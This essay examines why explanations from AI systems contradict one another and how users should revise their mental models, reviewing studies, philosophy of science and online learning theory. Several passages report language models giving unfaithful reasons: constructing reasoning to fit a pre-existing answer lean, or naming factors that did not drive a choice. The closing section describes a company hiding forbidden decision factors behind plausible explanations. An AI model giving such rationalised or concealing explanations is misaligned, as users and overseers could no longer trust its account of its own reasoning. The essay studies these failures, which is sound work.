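Both are more specific than *E*₀. Since −10 is below 0, the user must now expect an output of 0 for (20, −10). A correct prediction about one input has reversed the prediction about another. (The paper swaps 0 and 1 in parts of both examples, apparently by mistake.)

The user in this example acted reasonably. They expected the output, but the explanation contained a rule about inputs they had not asked about. A run of correct predictions is therefore not enough to show that a mental model has settled, because the accompanying explanations may still be changing it.

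Sensible people can also violate cautious monotonicity when they reason about probabilities. Suppose "expecting" something means considering it more than 70% likely. There is a 50% chance that it rains and Fireball wins, a 25% chance that it rains and Fireball loses, and a 25% chance that it stays dry and Fireball wins. Rain and a win for Fireball are each 75% likely, so we expect both. But if it rains, the chance of a win falls to 50/75, or 67%, and we no longer expect it. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that the principle fails when expectation is defined by a threshold like this. They defend it partly because it reduces how often people have to update their beliefs.

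Violations are more worrying in a system that reasons from precedents. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2021) studies a method in which more specific past cases override more general ones. In its invented legal system, courts have convicted one defendant of homicide and another of defamation, but acquitted a third who killed in self-defence and a fourth whose damaging allegation was true. The method predicts an acquittal for someone who killed in self-defence and made a true allegation, but a conviction for someone who killed in self-defence and made a false one. If a court hears the false-allegation case first and convicts, as predicted, the conviction becomes a precedent that overrides the self-defence acquittal. The method then predicts a conviction for the person who killed in self-defence and made a true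 allegation.

The same thing can happen with real precedents. Paulino-Passos and Toni applied the method to 32 American trade-secrets cases and constructed two new disputes, the second with one more factor in the defendant's favour. The method predicted that the plaintiff would win the first and lose the second. But once the first verdict was added to the precedents, the method predicted that the plaintiff would win the second too. A lawyer could therefore improve a client's prospects by choosing the order of the cases. A modified version avoids this by leaving out any precedent that it would have predicted correctly anyway.

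### Scope

Many apparent contradictions disappear once it is clear which cases each explanation covers. The person who likes the Fiat 500 for its size may need a small car for parking at work, but would otherwise love to drive a Humvee. "Because it is small" then applies only to cars for driving to work.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a pair (*R*, *g*), where *R*, the explanation's scope, is a region of inputs around the explained case and *g* is a simple rule that imitates the system within that region. The explanation's error is the share of inputs in *R* on which the rule and the system disagree. An output can contradict the explanation only if its input lies in *R*. Had *E*₀ come with the region "*f* up to 10", the output for (20, 5) would not have contradicted it.

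A scope can also allow for exceptions. Researchers measure a rule from the Anchor method by its coverage, which is the share of all inputs that meet its conditions, and its precision, which is the share of those inputs that get the same output as the explained case. Suppose a rule for rejecting loans has a precision of 95%. If a loan officer checks 20 random applications that meet its conditions, there is a 64% chance that at least one was approved, so a single approval would not contradict the rule. Ten approvals would be strong evidence that the true precision is below 95%.

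An explanation without a stated scope may imply nothing that anyone could check. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start with all the systems that could have produced a given output and ask how far an explanation narrows them down. They call the explanation informative if the remaining systems form a less complex set, where complexity is measured by how well the set can fit random labels. Gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, fail this test if the user knows only that the system is a differentiable function. Such a function can change direction immediately beyond the explained input, so its gradient at that input reveals nothing useful about other inputs. A gradient can become informative if the provider also guarantees that it holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.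 That guarantee also makes it possible for another case to contradict the explanation.

An explanation has the smallest possible scope when it applies only to the case it explains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that such an explanation has no error and is worthless. Günther and colleagues give the similar example of an "explanation" that merely repeats the output. The user learns nothing from it, even though it is perfectly faithful.

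Ruling out every possible contradiction can force an explanation to list nearly all of a case's features. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, use a dataset of 101 animals with 16 features each. Every animal that gives milk is a mammal, and every animal with feathers is a bird. So "it gives milk" seems a good explanation for classifying an antelope as a mammal, and "it has feathers" seems a good one for classifying a crow as a bird. But under these explanations, an animal that had both features would have to be both a mammal and a bird. When Amgoud and colleagues excluded all conflicts of this kind, the explanation for the antelope had to list 14 of its 16 features.

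Rules that hold for every possible input can never conflict, because an input that met the conditions of two conflicting rules would need two outputs. Conflicts can arise when a method checks its rules only against a sample of cases. Amgoud and colleagues proved that no such method can guarantee an explanation for every case, avoid all conflicts and leave out every condition that the sample does not require. For a zookeeper, the short explanations are clearly better, because no feathered animal gives milk. A lender has more reason to worry about conflicts, because some applicants do have unusual combinations of features.

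Narrow explanations are also hard to check. If an explanation covers one input in 10,000, a user will need to see about 10,000 random cases to find one that could contradict it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an artificial system with *d* features in which, for some inputs, any explanation based on a weighted sum must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than 3¹⁻ᵈ of all inputs. With ten features, that is about one input in 20,000. Their result applies to people who see only random cases. A user who can choose the inputs can check an explanation much more easily, because slightly altered versions of the explained case are likely to fall within the explanation's scope.

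An explanation can also avoid contradictions by being vague. Zhou and colleagues' rule about positive words in film reviews held 3.1% of the time. When they loosened it to hold about 90% of the time, its sharpness, a measure of how precise a claim is, fell from 99.8% to 28.6%. A score picked at random would then satisfy the rule about 71% of the time.

Someone also has to decide what the scope is. Dix and colleagues, who propose several strategies for keeping a system's explanations in agreement, suggest that explanations conflict only if their cases are close together. They calculate the distance between two cases as

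distance = Σ *w*_f (*X*_f − *Y*_f)²

where *w*_f is the importance that the explanation gives to the feature *f*. A large difference in an unimportant feature then hardly matters. This is sensible if the explanation is right about which features are important. But if it greatly exaggerates the importance of income, applicants with different incomes will count as too far apart to compare, and they are the ones whose decisions would reveal the mistake. It is safer to test the system itself, as the algorithms in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) do to estimate how far from a case its explanation still holds.

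The provider should also state the explanation's scope before the next case arrives. Otherwise, after approving the applicant who earns $2,500, the lender could claim that "income below $3,000" had applied only to people who earn more than $2,600. A claim like this could remove any contradiction, but someone who earns $2,550 and is deciding whether to apply could not have known that the explanation did not cover them.

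## Where contradictions come from

Even when an explanation has a clear scope, a contradiction shows only that something is wrong somewhere. At least five things could have produced the conflict between the lender's two decisions, the rejection that cited income and the approval that cited steady employment:

1. The officer filled a gap in an explanation wrongly. The system may have no cut-off at $3,000 and may instead weigh income against existing loans.
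2. An explanation was unfaithful. Steady employment may have played no part in the approval.
3. The system applies conflicting standards. It may have counted steady employment in favour of one applicant and ignored it for the other, for no good reason.
4. The explanation method varies by chance. Running it again on the rejected application might have produced a different main reason.
5. The lender updated the model between the two decisions.

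Several of these causes can occur at once, and they call for different responses. The officer can correct a wrong guess by revising her mental model, but if she revises it to fit a reason that came up by chance, she learns nothing about the system.

### Gaps that the user fills wrongly

Jacovi and colleagues describe what an explanation must contain so that the user doesn't have to guess. In their main example, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes the software misread a speed sign, so the car drives at 50 km/h where the limit is 20 and crashes into a wall. A complete explanation covers what in the input mattered (the sign and the debris), how the system represented it (as a limit of 50), and a contrast (with a clean camera, the car would have kept to 20). It also separately identifies any cause that did not affect how the software represented the road, such as a hidden bump that threw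 the car off course.

Most of the methods that Jacovi and colleagues examined supply only one or two of the three main parts:

| Form of explanation | What it gives | What the user has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| A similar case from the training data | A contrast | Which likeness mattered, and how the system represented it |
| Highlighted words | What in the input mattered | How the system represented those words, and the contrast |
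| A concept or short sentence, such as "it has whiskers" | How the system represented the input | What in the input caused this, and the contrast |

The system labels the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" positive and highlights "Mexican". The highlighting implies that some other word in its place would change the label, but doesn't show which one. A user might guess that the country matters and expect a different label for "Best Indian I've ever had!". The system labels that review positive too, and changes its label only for "Best fish I've ever had!". The highlighting picked out the right word both times, but the user supplied the wrong contrast.

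In the cat example, the contradiction arises because the explanation omits that the system mistook long grass for whiskers. When shown a tortoise in similar grass, the system answers "carnivore", contrary to the user's expectation, and again gives whiskers as the reason. Neither explanation is false, because the network did register whiskers in both pictures.

The same explanation can also mislead by not showing what would happen if the picture were different. Some methods show that a network detects a concept, but not that its decision depends on that concept. A user who then edits the whiskers and the grass out of the picture may find that the system still outputs "carnivore".

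The loan officer made a guess of this kind when she supplied the figure of $3,000. The explanation "Income was the main reason" identifies what mattered but not how much income would have been enough.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that contradictions arise systematically from missing information. That conclusion was hard to avoid because their examples set aside whether the explanations were faithful, which left the user's wrong guesses as the only source of contradiction they could find. Their account is also dated in one respect, since the language models they had in mind produced short justifications like "because it has whiskers". A current chatbot can easily write an explanation that states which feature it used, how it interpreted that feature and what would have changed the result. This leaves the user little to guess, but all three parts could be false.

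### An unfaithful explanation or a faulty decision

According to Camburu and colleagues, when a system gives two contradictory explanations, at least one explanation misdescribes how the system reached its output, the system reached an output by a faulty process, or both. The contradiction alone does not show which of these is true.

Their dog example could involve either fault. The system answers "yes" to "Is there an animal in the image?", explaining that there is a dog, and "no" to "Can you see a Husky in the image?", explaining that there is no dog. If it missed the dog the second time, both explanations are faithful and the fault is in its vision. But it may have detected the dog both times and answered "no" because the dog is a poodle. In that case, both answers are correct and the second explanation is unfaithful.

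*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with higher stakes. A self-driving car stops, and a passenger asks twice, in slightly different words, why it stopped. The car cites a red light the first time and a green light the second. If the light was red, the car drove correctly and needs a better explanation module, but if it was green, the car should not be on the road.

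### Early searches for contradictory explanations

Camburu and colleagues also built an automatic search for contradictory explanations. They tried it on a small neural network that reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The network writes an explanation of its verdict in a sentence. The search has four steps:

1. Train a second network to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
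2. Take an explanation that the original system has given and write statements that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its terms into a sentence pattern typical of a different verdict. "Dog is a type of animal" becomes "dog is not animal".
3. Use the backward network to produce a new hypothesis for each of these statements.
4. Give the original system the same premise with the new hypothesis, and check whether its explanation matches one of the contradictory statements word for word.

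One premise described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. Given the hypothesis that a guy is outside in the snow, the system answered that the premise implies it and explained that snowboarding is done outside. The search then produced the simpler hypothesis that the guy is outside. The system answered that the premise contradicts this hypothesis and explained that snowboarding is not done outside.

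Starting from 9,824 test cases, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs, of which 540 were distinct. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests that about 443 of the distinct pairs were realistic. They also read the first 50 test cases, a random 20 of those that mentioned women and all 16 that mentioned snowboarding, and found no contradictions. A user who only notices contradictions by chance could therefore consider a system coherent even though a search would find hundreds.

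Camburu and colleagues did not investigate which of the two faults was responsible, but the design of their system suggests an answer. The system wrote the explanation first, and a separate component then chose the verdict from the explanation alone, so most of these contradictions probably came from faulty decisions.

Jang and colleagues kept the backward network but found a better way to write the contradictory statements. They added "not" as well as deleting it, and swapped in antonyms and unrelated nouns from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. On the language model WT5-base, their search found a contradiction for 12.88% of the test cases in 40 minutes. The older search took ten days and found one for 2.19%. Both searches used the same model, so the rate depends on the search as much as the model, and even 12.88% may understate how often the model contradicts itself.

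A model with better explanations could still contradict itself more often. On a set of common-sense questions, human judges gave WT5-base's explanations an average score of 0.55 out of 1 and those of a model called CAGE 0.43, but the search found contradictions in 0.95% of cases for WT5-base and 0.42% for CAGE. Both models are tiny by current standards, so these rates are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

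### Contradictions in recent language models

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, ran a simpler test on 15 much larger models. They asked 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second question reversed the first. When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that places on different continents are not south of one another in any practical sense, and answered "no" again. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts.

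Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its answers to similar questions leaned the same way as the error. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, on 0.04% (two pairs).

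They think the models often lean towards "yes" or "no" from the start and then construct reasons to fit. As evidence, they cite traces of the lean that they found inside the networks before the reasoning began. But they acknowledge that a change of wording may instead cause a model to recall different facts. In that case the written reasoning could be faithful and the error could be in the recall, as with the dog that the system detected only once.

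Other tests leave explanations out, so any conflict they find must lie in the decisions. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) gave several models 350 logic questions, each in five versions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3%. GPT-5.4 got all five right for 86.6%. Putting a question into the passive voice made almost no difference. Most of the inconsistency came from versions such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?", which few users would write.

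In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) instructed language models to rewrite complaints about financial companies in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, while keeping every fact. Three AI systems then decided what each customer should receive. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time.

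Some rewrites altered the facts. Two other language models, acting as auditors, flagged important changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them, but the inconsistency persisted among rewrites that neither had flagged. In the one system that Priest analysed in detail, the social style of the writing accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from incidental wording, the order in which the options appeared and random noise. Some of the decisions were arbitrary, so "conflicting standards" does not fully describe the inconsistency. An explanation that cited only the facts of the complaint could not account for the difference between two such decisions.

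Separate evidence indicates that explanations misstate what influenced a model's choice. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, had eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models choose a financial advisor for invented clients and name the three of 18 client characteristics that had most influenced the choice. The researchers then changed one characteristic at a time. In 57.6% of cases, a characteristic the model had not named affected the choice more than one it had named.

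That figure makes the explanations look worse than they are, because it compares the weakest of three named characteristics with the strongest of 15 others. On average, the three named characteristics had slightly more effect than the three strongest unnamed ones. The explanations were mostly incomplete, and a user who assumed they were complete would find contradictions. Incomplete explanations can still be useful, and Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves help observers predict the models' behavior.

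A model's stated reasons can also stay nearly the same when its answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examines 71 pairs of responses in which the same model gave opposite answers under two conditions. The reasoning in these pairs had a similarity score of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for pairs with the same answer and 0.14 for unrelated responses. If the reasoning fits both answers equally well, a user can't use it to predict which one the model will give.

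### Explanations that vary by chance

A method can give two explanations of the same decision even when the system and the input have not changed. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system refuses a loan to an applicant called Alice. SHAP gives the main reasons as the size of the loan, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. On a second run, it gives three entirely different main reasons: her savings, her current account and her credit history.

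The variation comes from sampling. To measure a feature's effect, SHAP compares the system's output with and without it. The system needs a value for every feature, so SHAP fills in the omitted ones from a sample of other people's records, often about 100. A new sample changes the scores slightly, which is enough to reorder features with nearly equal scores.

How much this matters depends on the data. Hwang and colleagues found that, with one type of neural network and a large set of credit records, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs. Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of the records made the results much steadier but often moved them further from those obtained with the full data, so a user who sees the same reasons every time can't conclude that they are right.

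*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that language models can also give different outputs, and different explanations of them, for identical inputs. Pawar and colleagues repeated their queries at the setting meant to minimise randomness. When the models had to choose reasons from a fixed list, about 24% of the positions in the top three changed between runs. When they could use their own words, 93% changed, although much of that was probably rephrasing.

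### Updates between cases

An improved model can still break a user's expectations. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) borrows a concept from software engineering to define when an update is safe for a particular user. Let *m*(*x*) mean that the user trusts the system on the input *x*, and let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the system before and after the update. The update is compatible with the user's mental model if, for every *x*,

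*m*(*x*) and *f*₁(*x*) is right ⇒ *f*₂(*x*) is right.

An update to an AI system can be defined as compatible if the new version makes no new mistakes where the user has learned to rely on the old one. A compatible update can still contradict the user's mental model. For example, if a loan officer knows that the system always wrongly rejects self-employed applicants, an update that corrects this error is compatible by this definition, but the next approval of a self-employed applicant will contradict what she has learned about the system.

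Average scores don't show how many individual answers change between model versions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They counted a change as reliable if it was statistically significant and moved the success rate by at least 20 percentage points. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on 100 hard mathematics problems, doing better on 17 of them but worse on six. Across all the upgrades and question sets, results got reliably worse on between 4.4% and 15% of questions.

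Some of these changes are in formatting rather than judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on following instructions, but the gap almost vanished when the scoring ignored small formatting differences. Some updates change little. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that only 2.3% of judgements got worse from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash under one prompt, although the rate was much higher under another prompt for nearly all the model families in the study.

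Users may not notice an update. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had people search for matches to historical photographs with one of two face-recognition models, and sometimes switched the model between searches without telling them. In a second study, ten regular users of a photo-identification website kept diaries while trying both models. People had difficulty noticing the changes and developed conflicting theories about how the models differed. A user who misses an update could easily attribute a contradiction to their own misunderstanding.

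### Telling the sources apart

The loan officer could first resubmit both applications several times without changes. If the decision or the main reason varies within the same day, chance is involved. If the results are steady but differ from last week's, an update is more likely.

Repeating a case a few times may not reveal randomness to the officer. If a system approves a certain application nine times out of ten, there is a 59% chance that five attempts will all end in approval. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small models in which asking each question once missed 42% of the questions whose answers had reliably changed between versions.

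She should also check which version of the model made each decision, although a matching version label doesn't prove that the model was unchanged. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on a dated release of GPT-4o. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 was zero in all eight runs in June, with the same procedure and label. The researchers believe that only a silent update could explain this.

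*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests that a silent change may explain a smaller discrepancy, in which Claude Sonnet 4 produced database code that passed every test one day and failed one the next. But a single failure could easily be chance. Regularly rerunning a set of old cases is a better safeguard than relying on the label.

If the results are steady and the version has not changed, the next check is to vary one feature at a time. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of investigation. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random number. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but it did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b" reduced this to one of 30, which showed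 that the original names were misleading the model.

The loan officer can use the same method to find what separates her two applicants. She starts with the rejected application and changes its features one at a time to match the approved application. At some point the decision must flip. If it flips when she removes the two existing loans, her guess about a fixed income cut-off was wrong. That result also suggests that the second explanation, which cited employment, left out something important. If the decision flips when she changes the wording of a job title, the system's standards are at fault.

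Testing a feature by changing it alone can miss a real cause. If an applicant has a low income and a recent default, and either is enough for a rejection, correcting only one will not change the decision. Pawar and colleagues therefore also ran the opposite test, keeping one feature and masking the rest to see whether the decision stayed the same. The size of the change also matters. In their experiments, replacing a value with a very similar one had less effect than replacing it with a very different one.

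Some results have no explanation that a user could apply elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues mention stories in which a character's name switched from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes to the prompt, and filtered such cases out of their evaluation. Looking inside the network does not yet replace experiments. The same researchers gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none of them improved its predictions of how changes to a prompt would affect the model.

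The remaining check is to try the explanations on cases where the true cause is known. Researchers often plant a hint in a prompt, such as a suggested answer to an exam question, then remove it. If the model's answer changes, the hint mattered and a faithful explanation should mention it. This tests how far to trust a system's explanations in general, but success may not carry over to ordinary cases. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only two on ordinary benchmark questions. A lender whose system passed such a test would still know little about why the system approved the applicant who earned $2,500.

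## The argument for treating a contradiction as a reason to revise

Jacovi and colleagues argue only briefly that a contradiction is "not a failure state", and they never set out the argument step by step. A reconstruction needs five premises:

1. Explanations serve to let users predict new cases.
2. No usable explanation is complete, so users have to fill gaps.
3. A contradiction shows that something in the user's mental model, or in what it rests on, is false.
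4. The user can revise the mental model to remove the contradiction without losing its earlier successes.
5. Repeated revision leads towards an accurate mental model.

If all five hold, a contradiction is a reason to revise and go on, and not a sign that the explanation has failed.

Jacovi and colleagues state the first premise and nearly state the second. The third adds the words "or in what it rests on", which makes it weaker than their claim that the mental model itself is at fault. The fourth spells out what they mean by adjusting a model so that it is coherent across cases. The fifth is the largest addition, since they claim only that the process ends in a coherent mental model. But few users would bother with this process if it didn't also make their mental models more accurate.

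### Prediction and gaps

People also use explanations to assign blame and to teach. Jacovi and colleagues set these uses aside because they think both build on prediction. Setting them aside is reasonable for a loan officer, but less so for a rejected applicant who is preparing an appeal and wants a reason the lender will stand by. If the lender ignores that reason in the next case, the applicant has grounds for complaint, even if the contradiction helps her predict the system.

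The second premise holds even for much better explanations than most systems give. Suppose the lender tells the first applicant that $2,800 a month was too little and $3,000 would have been enough. The applicant still doesn't know whether the same figure applies to people without loans. An explanation that settled this for every possible applicant would have to describe the whole system. But this doesn't show that users' guesses cause every contradiction.

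### Which belief is at fault

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early 20th century, argued that no experiment can test a hypothesis in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes his best-known example. The theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and an experiment by Léon Foucault indicated the opposite. Many physicists thought this refuted the particle theory. Duhem replied that the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water acts on the particles, and that those assumptions might be wrong.

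If a hypothesis *H* and the background assumptions *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ together imply an observation, and the observation does not occur, then at least one of *H*, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ is false, but logic alone does not determine which.

The loan officer hypothesized that the system rejects everyone who earns less than $3,000. To infer this from the first explanation and apply it to the second applicant, she also had to assume that the explanation was faithful and that the lender had not changed the model in the meantime. The approval contradicts these beliefs taken together.

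In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1951) extended the problem to all knowledge. He held that our beliefs face experience "only as a corporate body", and that we can keep any one of them if we change enough of the others. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none could give up the belief, or could decide that they are on the wrong street or hallucinating. Philosophers now call the difficulty of assigning blame for a failed prediction the Duhem-Quine problem.

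The third premise survives, but only because it doesn't say which belief is false.

Larry Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects that philosophers have drawn dramatic conclusions from this problem by treating every logically possible response as a reasonable one. He is right that some responses are much better than others, and a user can often estimate which belief is most likely to be false. Suppose that before the second decision the officer thinks there is a 50% chance that her cut-off is wrong, a 20% chance that the explanation is unfaithful and a 2% chance that the lender has changed the model. If these are independent, and any one of them would be enough to produce the contradiction, the chance that at least one is the case is

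1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.98) = 0.608.

Once the contradiction appears, the chance that her cut-off is wrong rises to 0.5 / 0.608, or 82%, and the chance that the explanation is unfaithful rises to 33%. These add up to more than 100% because more than one thing can be wrong at once. She should suspect her own guess first, as Jacovi and colleagues recommend.

Suppose instead that the explanation had stated that the system rejects everyone who earns less than $3,000. The officer has almost nothing to guess, so the chance that she has misunderstood is perhaps 5%. With the other figures unchanged, the contradiction raises that chance to only 20%, while the chance that the explanation is unfaithful rises to 78%. When an explanation spells out more, a contradiction is stronger evidence that the explanation is unfaithful and weaker evidence that the user has misunderstood it. This is awkward for Jacovi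 and colleagues, who also want explanations to spell out more.

### Exceptions that save a mental model

The fourth premise is true for a disappointing reason. Let *h* be the user's mental model, *f* the system and *x*₀ the case that contradicts *h*. The user can always adopt a new model *h*′, where

*h*′(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*₀), and *h*′(*x*) = *h*(*x*) for every other *x*.

The loan officer can believe that the system rejects everyone who earns less than $3,000, except for the one applicant it approved. This removes the contradiction and keeps every earlier success, but it leaves all her other predictions unchanged. If the original rule was wrong for 30% of low earners, she will still be wrong for about 30 of the next hundred, and she can add an exception for each of them. This method fails only when a system gives different outputs for the same input.

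Some exceptions are useful. "The system rejects people who earn less than $3,000, unless they have no loans" also removes the contradiction, and it changes what the officer expects for every low earner without loans. The next such applicant could prove her wrong. A user learns something from a revision only if it changes a prediction about a case she has not yet seen.

Astronomers have made both successful and unsuccessful revisions of this type. When Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, they kept the theory and gave up the belief that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but there was no such planet. Einstein's general theory of relativity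 eventually explained the oddity. The Vulcan hypothesis was wrong, but it was a better revision than "Newton's theory holds except for Mercury" because astronomers could test it by looking for the planet.

Quine thought that people generally respond to a failed prediction by changing as few beliefs as possible, starting with the least central ones. By that standard, adding a single exception is an excellent revision, because it is about the smallest change possible. He also thought that people value simplicity and broad scope, which count against a growing list of exceptions. Coherence, as Jacovi and colleagues define it, does not distinguish between the two kinds of revision.

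### How many mistakes revision takes

The best support for the fifth premise comes from learning theory, the mathematical study of how a learner can improve from examples. In *online learning*, the learner receives cases one at a time, predicts the answer to each, sees the right answer and updates. *Online Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) illustrates this with someone who buys a papaya every day, predicts from its colour and shape whether it will be tasty, and then eats it. A user who checks a mental model against an AI system's decisions one at a time is in the same position.

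Suppose the lender's system rejects applicants for one or more of three faults: an income below $3,000, existing loans, and less than a year in the job. The loan officer doesn't know which of the three count. Each either counts or does not, so there are 2³ = 8 candidate models, including one in which nothing counts and the system approves everyone.

The officer could pick any candidate that fits the cases so far and use it until it fails. Each mistake then eliminates at least the candidate she was using. The true one never fails, so she can make at most seven mistakes.

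She will do better if she predicts what most of the remaining candidates imply. Each time that prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates drop out, so after *M* mistakes no more than 8 / 2ᴹ are left. The true candidate always remains, so *M* can't be more than three. With *N* candidates, she will make at most *N* − 1 mistakes using the first method and log₂ *N* using the second, which computer scientists call Halving. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) traces the use of Halving for such mistake bounds to a 1988 paper by Nick Littlestone.

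The table follows the officer through three applicants, assuming that only existing loans count and that the applicant who earns $2,500 has none.

| Applicant | Candidates that imply rejection | Candidates that imply approval | Officer's prediction | System's decision | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,800, two loans, steady job | 6 | 2 | Reject | Reject | 6 |
| $2,500, no loans, steady job | 4 | 2 | Reject | Approve | 2 |
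| $5,000, no loans, new job | 1 | 1 | Either | Approve | 1 |

Her correct prediction about the first applicant eliminated two candidates, and her mistake about the second eliminated four. Shalev-Shwartz notes that, in general, a learner who is likely to be wrong about a case is also likely to learn a lot from it. To this extent, Jacovi and colleagues are right to welcome contradictions.

The bound limits how often the officer is wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that she will find the true model. If every applicant she saw had a high income, no loans and a steady job, all eight candidate models would imply approval, so she would make no mistakes but couldn't tell which model was true.

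The bound also depends heavily on how many candidates she considers. With 20 possible faults instead of three, and the same kind of rule, she has about a million candidates but makes at most 20 mistakes. If she allows for any pattern of decisions, the bound rises to 1,048,576 mistakes, one for each possible combination of the 20 faults. She is then memorising decisions, much like the user who adds an exception for every awkward case.

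With infinitely many candidates, the number of mistakes may have no limit. Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, consider a cut-off that could lie anywhere on a continuous scale. An opponent who chooses the cases can make the learner wrong every time by always picking the value halfway between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes". But each mistake halves the range of incomes where the cut-off could lie, so ten mistakes shrink a range of $4,000 to about $4. A count of mistakes can therefore make a user's progress look worse than it is.

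### When the true model is not among the candidates

Both limits assume that one of the candidates is true. Suppose instead that the system rejects only people who have both a low income and existing loans. None of the eight candidates describes this system, because in each of them any fault that counts is enough for rejection by itself. The officer's first two cases go as before and leave two candidates, both of which imply that anyone with loans will be rejected. The system then approves someone with loans and a good income, which rules out both candidates. The proof no longer works, because it relied on at least one candidate remaining. Sutherland and Hu point out that nothing can be guaranteed without some restriction on the answers, because each answer could be the opposite of the learner's prediction.

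A more forgiving method keeps every candidate but gives it less weight each time it is wrong. Over *T* cases, the learner's expected number of mistakes then exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(0.5 × ln *N* × *T*).

With eight candidates and 100 cases, this is about ten, so if the best candidate is wrong 30 times, the officer can expect to be wrong up to about 40 times. Repeated revision can therefore bring users close to the best mental model they consider, but that model may be poor. For a large neural network, a short list of rules that a person can remember will almost certainly not include the true one.

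These guarantees hold even if the officer sees only decisions and no explanations. An explanation can shorten her list of candidates. If she reads that income was a reason for the first rejection, she can discard the candidates in which income doesn't count. That leaves four, and if the explanation is faithful, she will make at most two mistakes instead of three. But if only loans count, she has discarded the true candidate. The remaining four all imply that the system will reject the applicant who earns $2,500, so the approval eliminates them all. She therefore loses the guarantee of at most three mistakes, which she would have had without the false explanation.

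### When the explainer hides its reasons

A false explanation may be deliberate. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a company that explains its decisions over the internet to a nightclub bouncer. Because it is illegal to turn people away for their skin colour, a bouncer who does so will give them another reason that they are likely to accept.

Le Merrer and Trédan hold the company to strict rules. Each explanation must be true of the person who receives it and must fit the decision. It must also be a sufficient reason, so a bouncer who refuses someone "because you are in disguise" is committed to refusing everyone in disguise. A dishonest company can still hide its reasons in three steps:

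1. Make the decision, using whatever features it likes, including forbidden ones such as age or sex.
2. Build a second model that ignores the forbidden features but gives this particular person the same decision.
3. Explain the second model, and present the result as the reason for the decision.

A suitable second model always exists. For example, a model could refuse entry only to people with this exact combination of features, which amounts to the explanation "because it is specifically you". This is the loan officer's one-case exception again, but here the company uses it to protect an explanation. More natural models are also easy to find, because exactly half of all possible models that ignore the forbidden features give any particular person the decision the company wants. This is because each model has an opposite that reverses all its decisions. A user who has only one explanation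 therefore can't tell whether it is honest.

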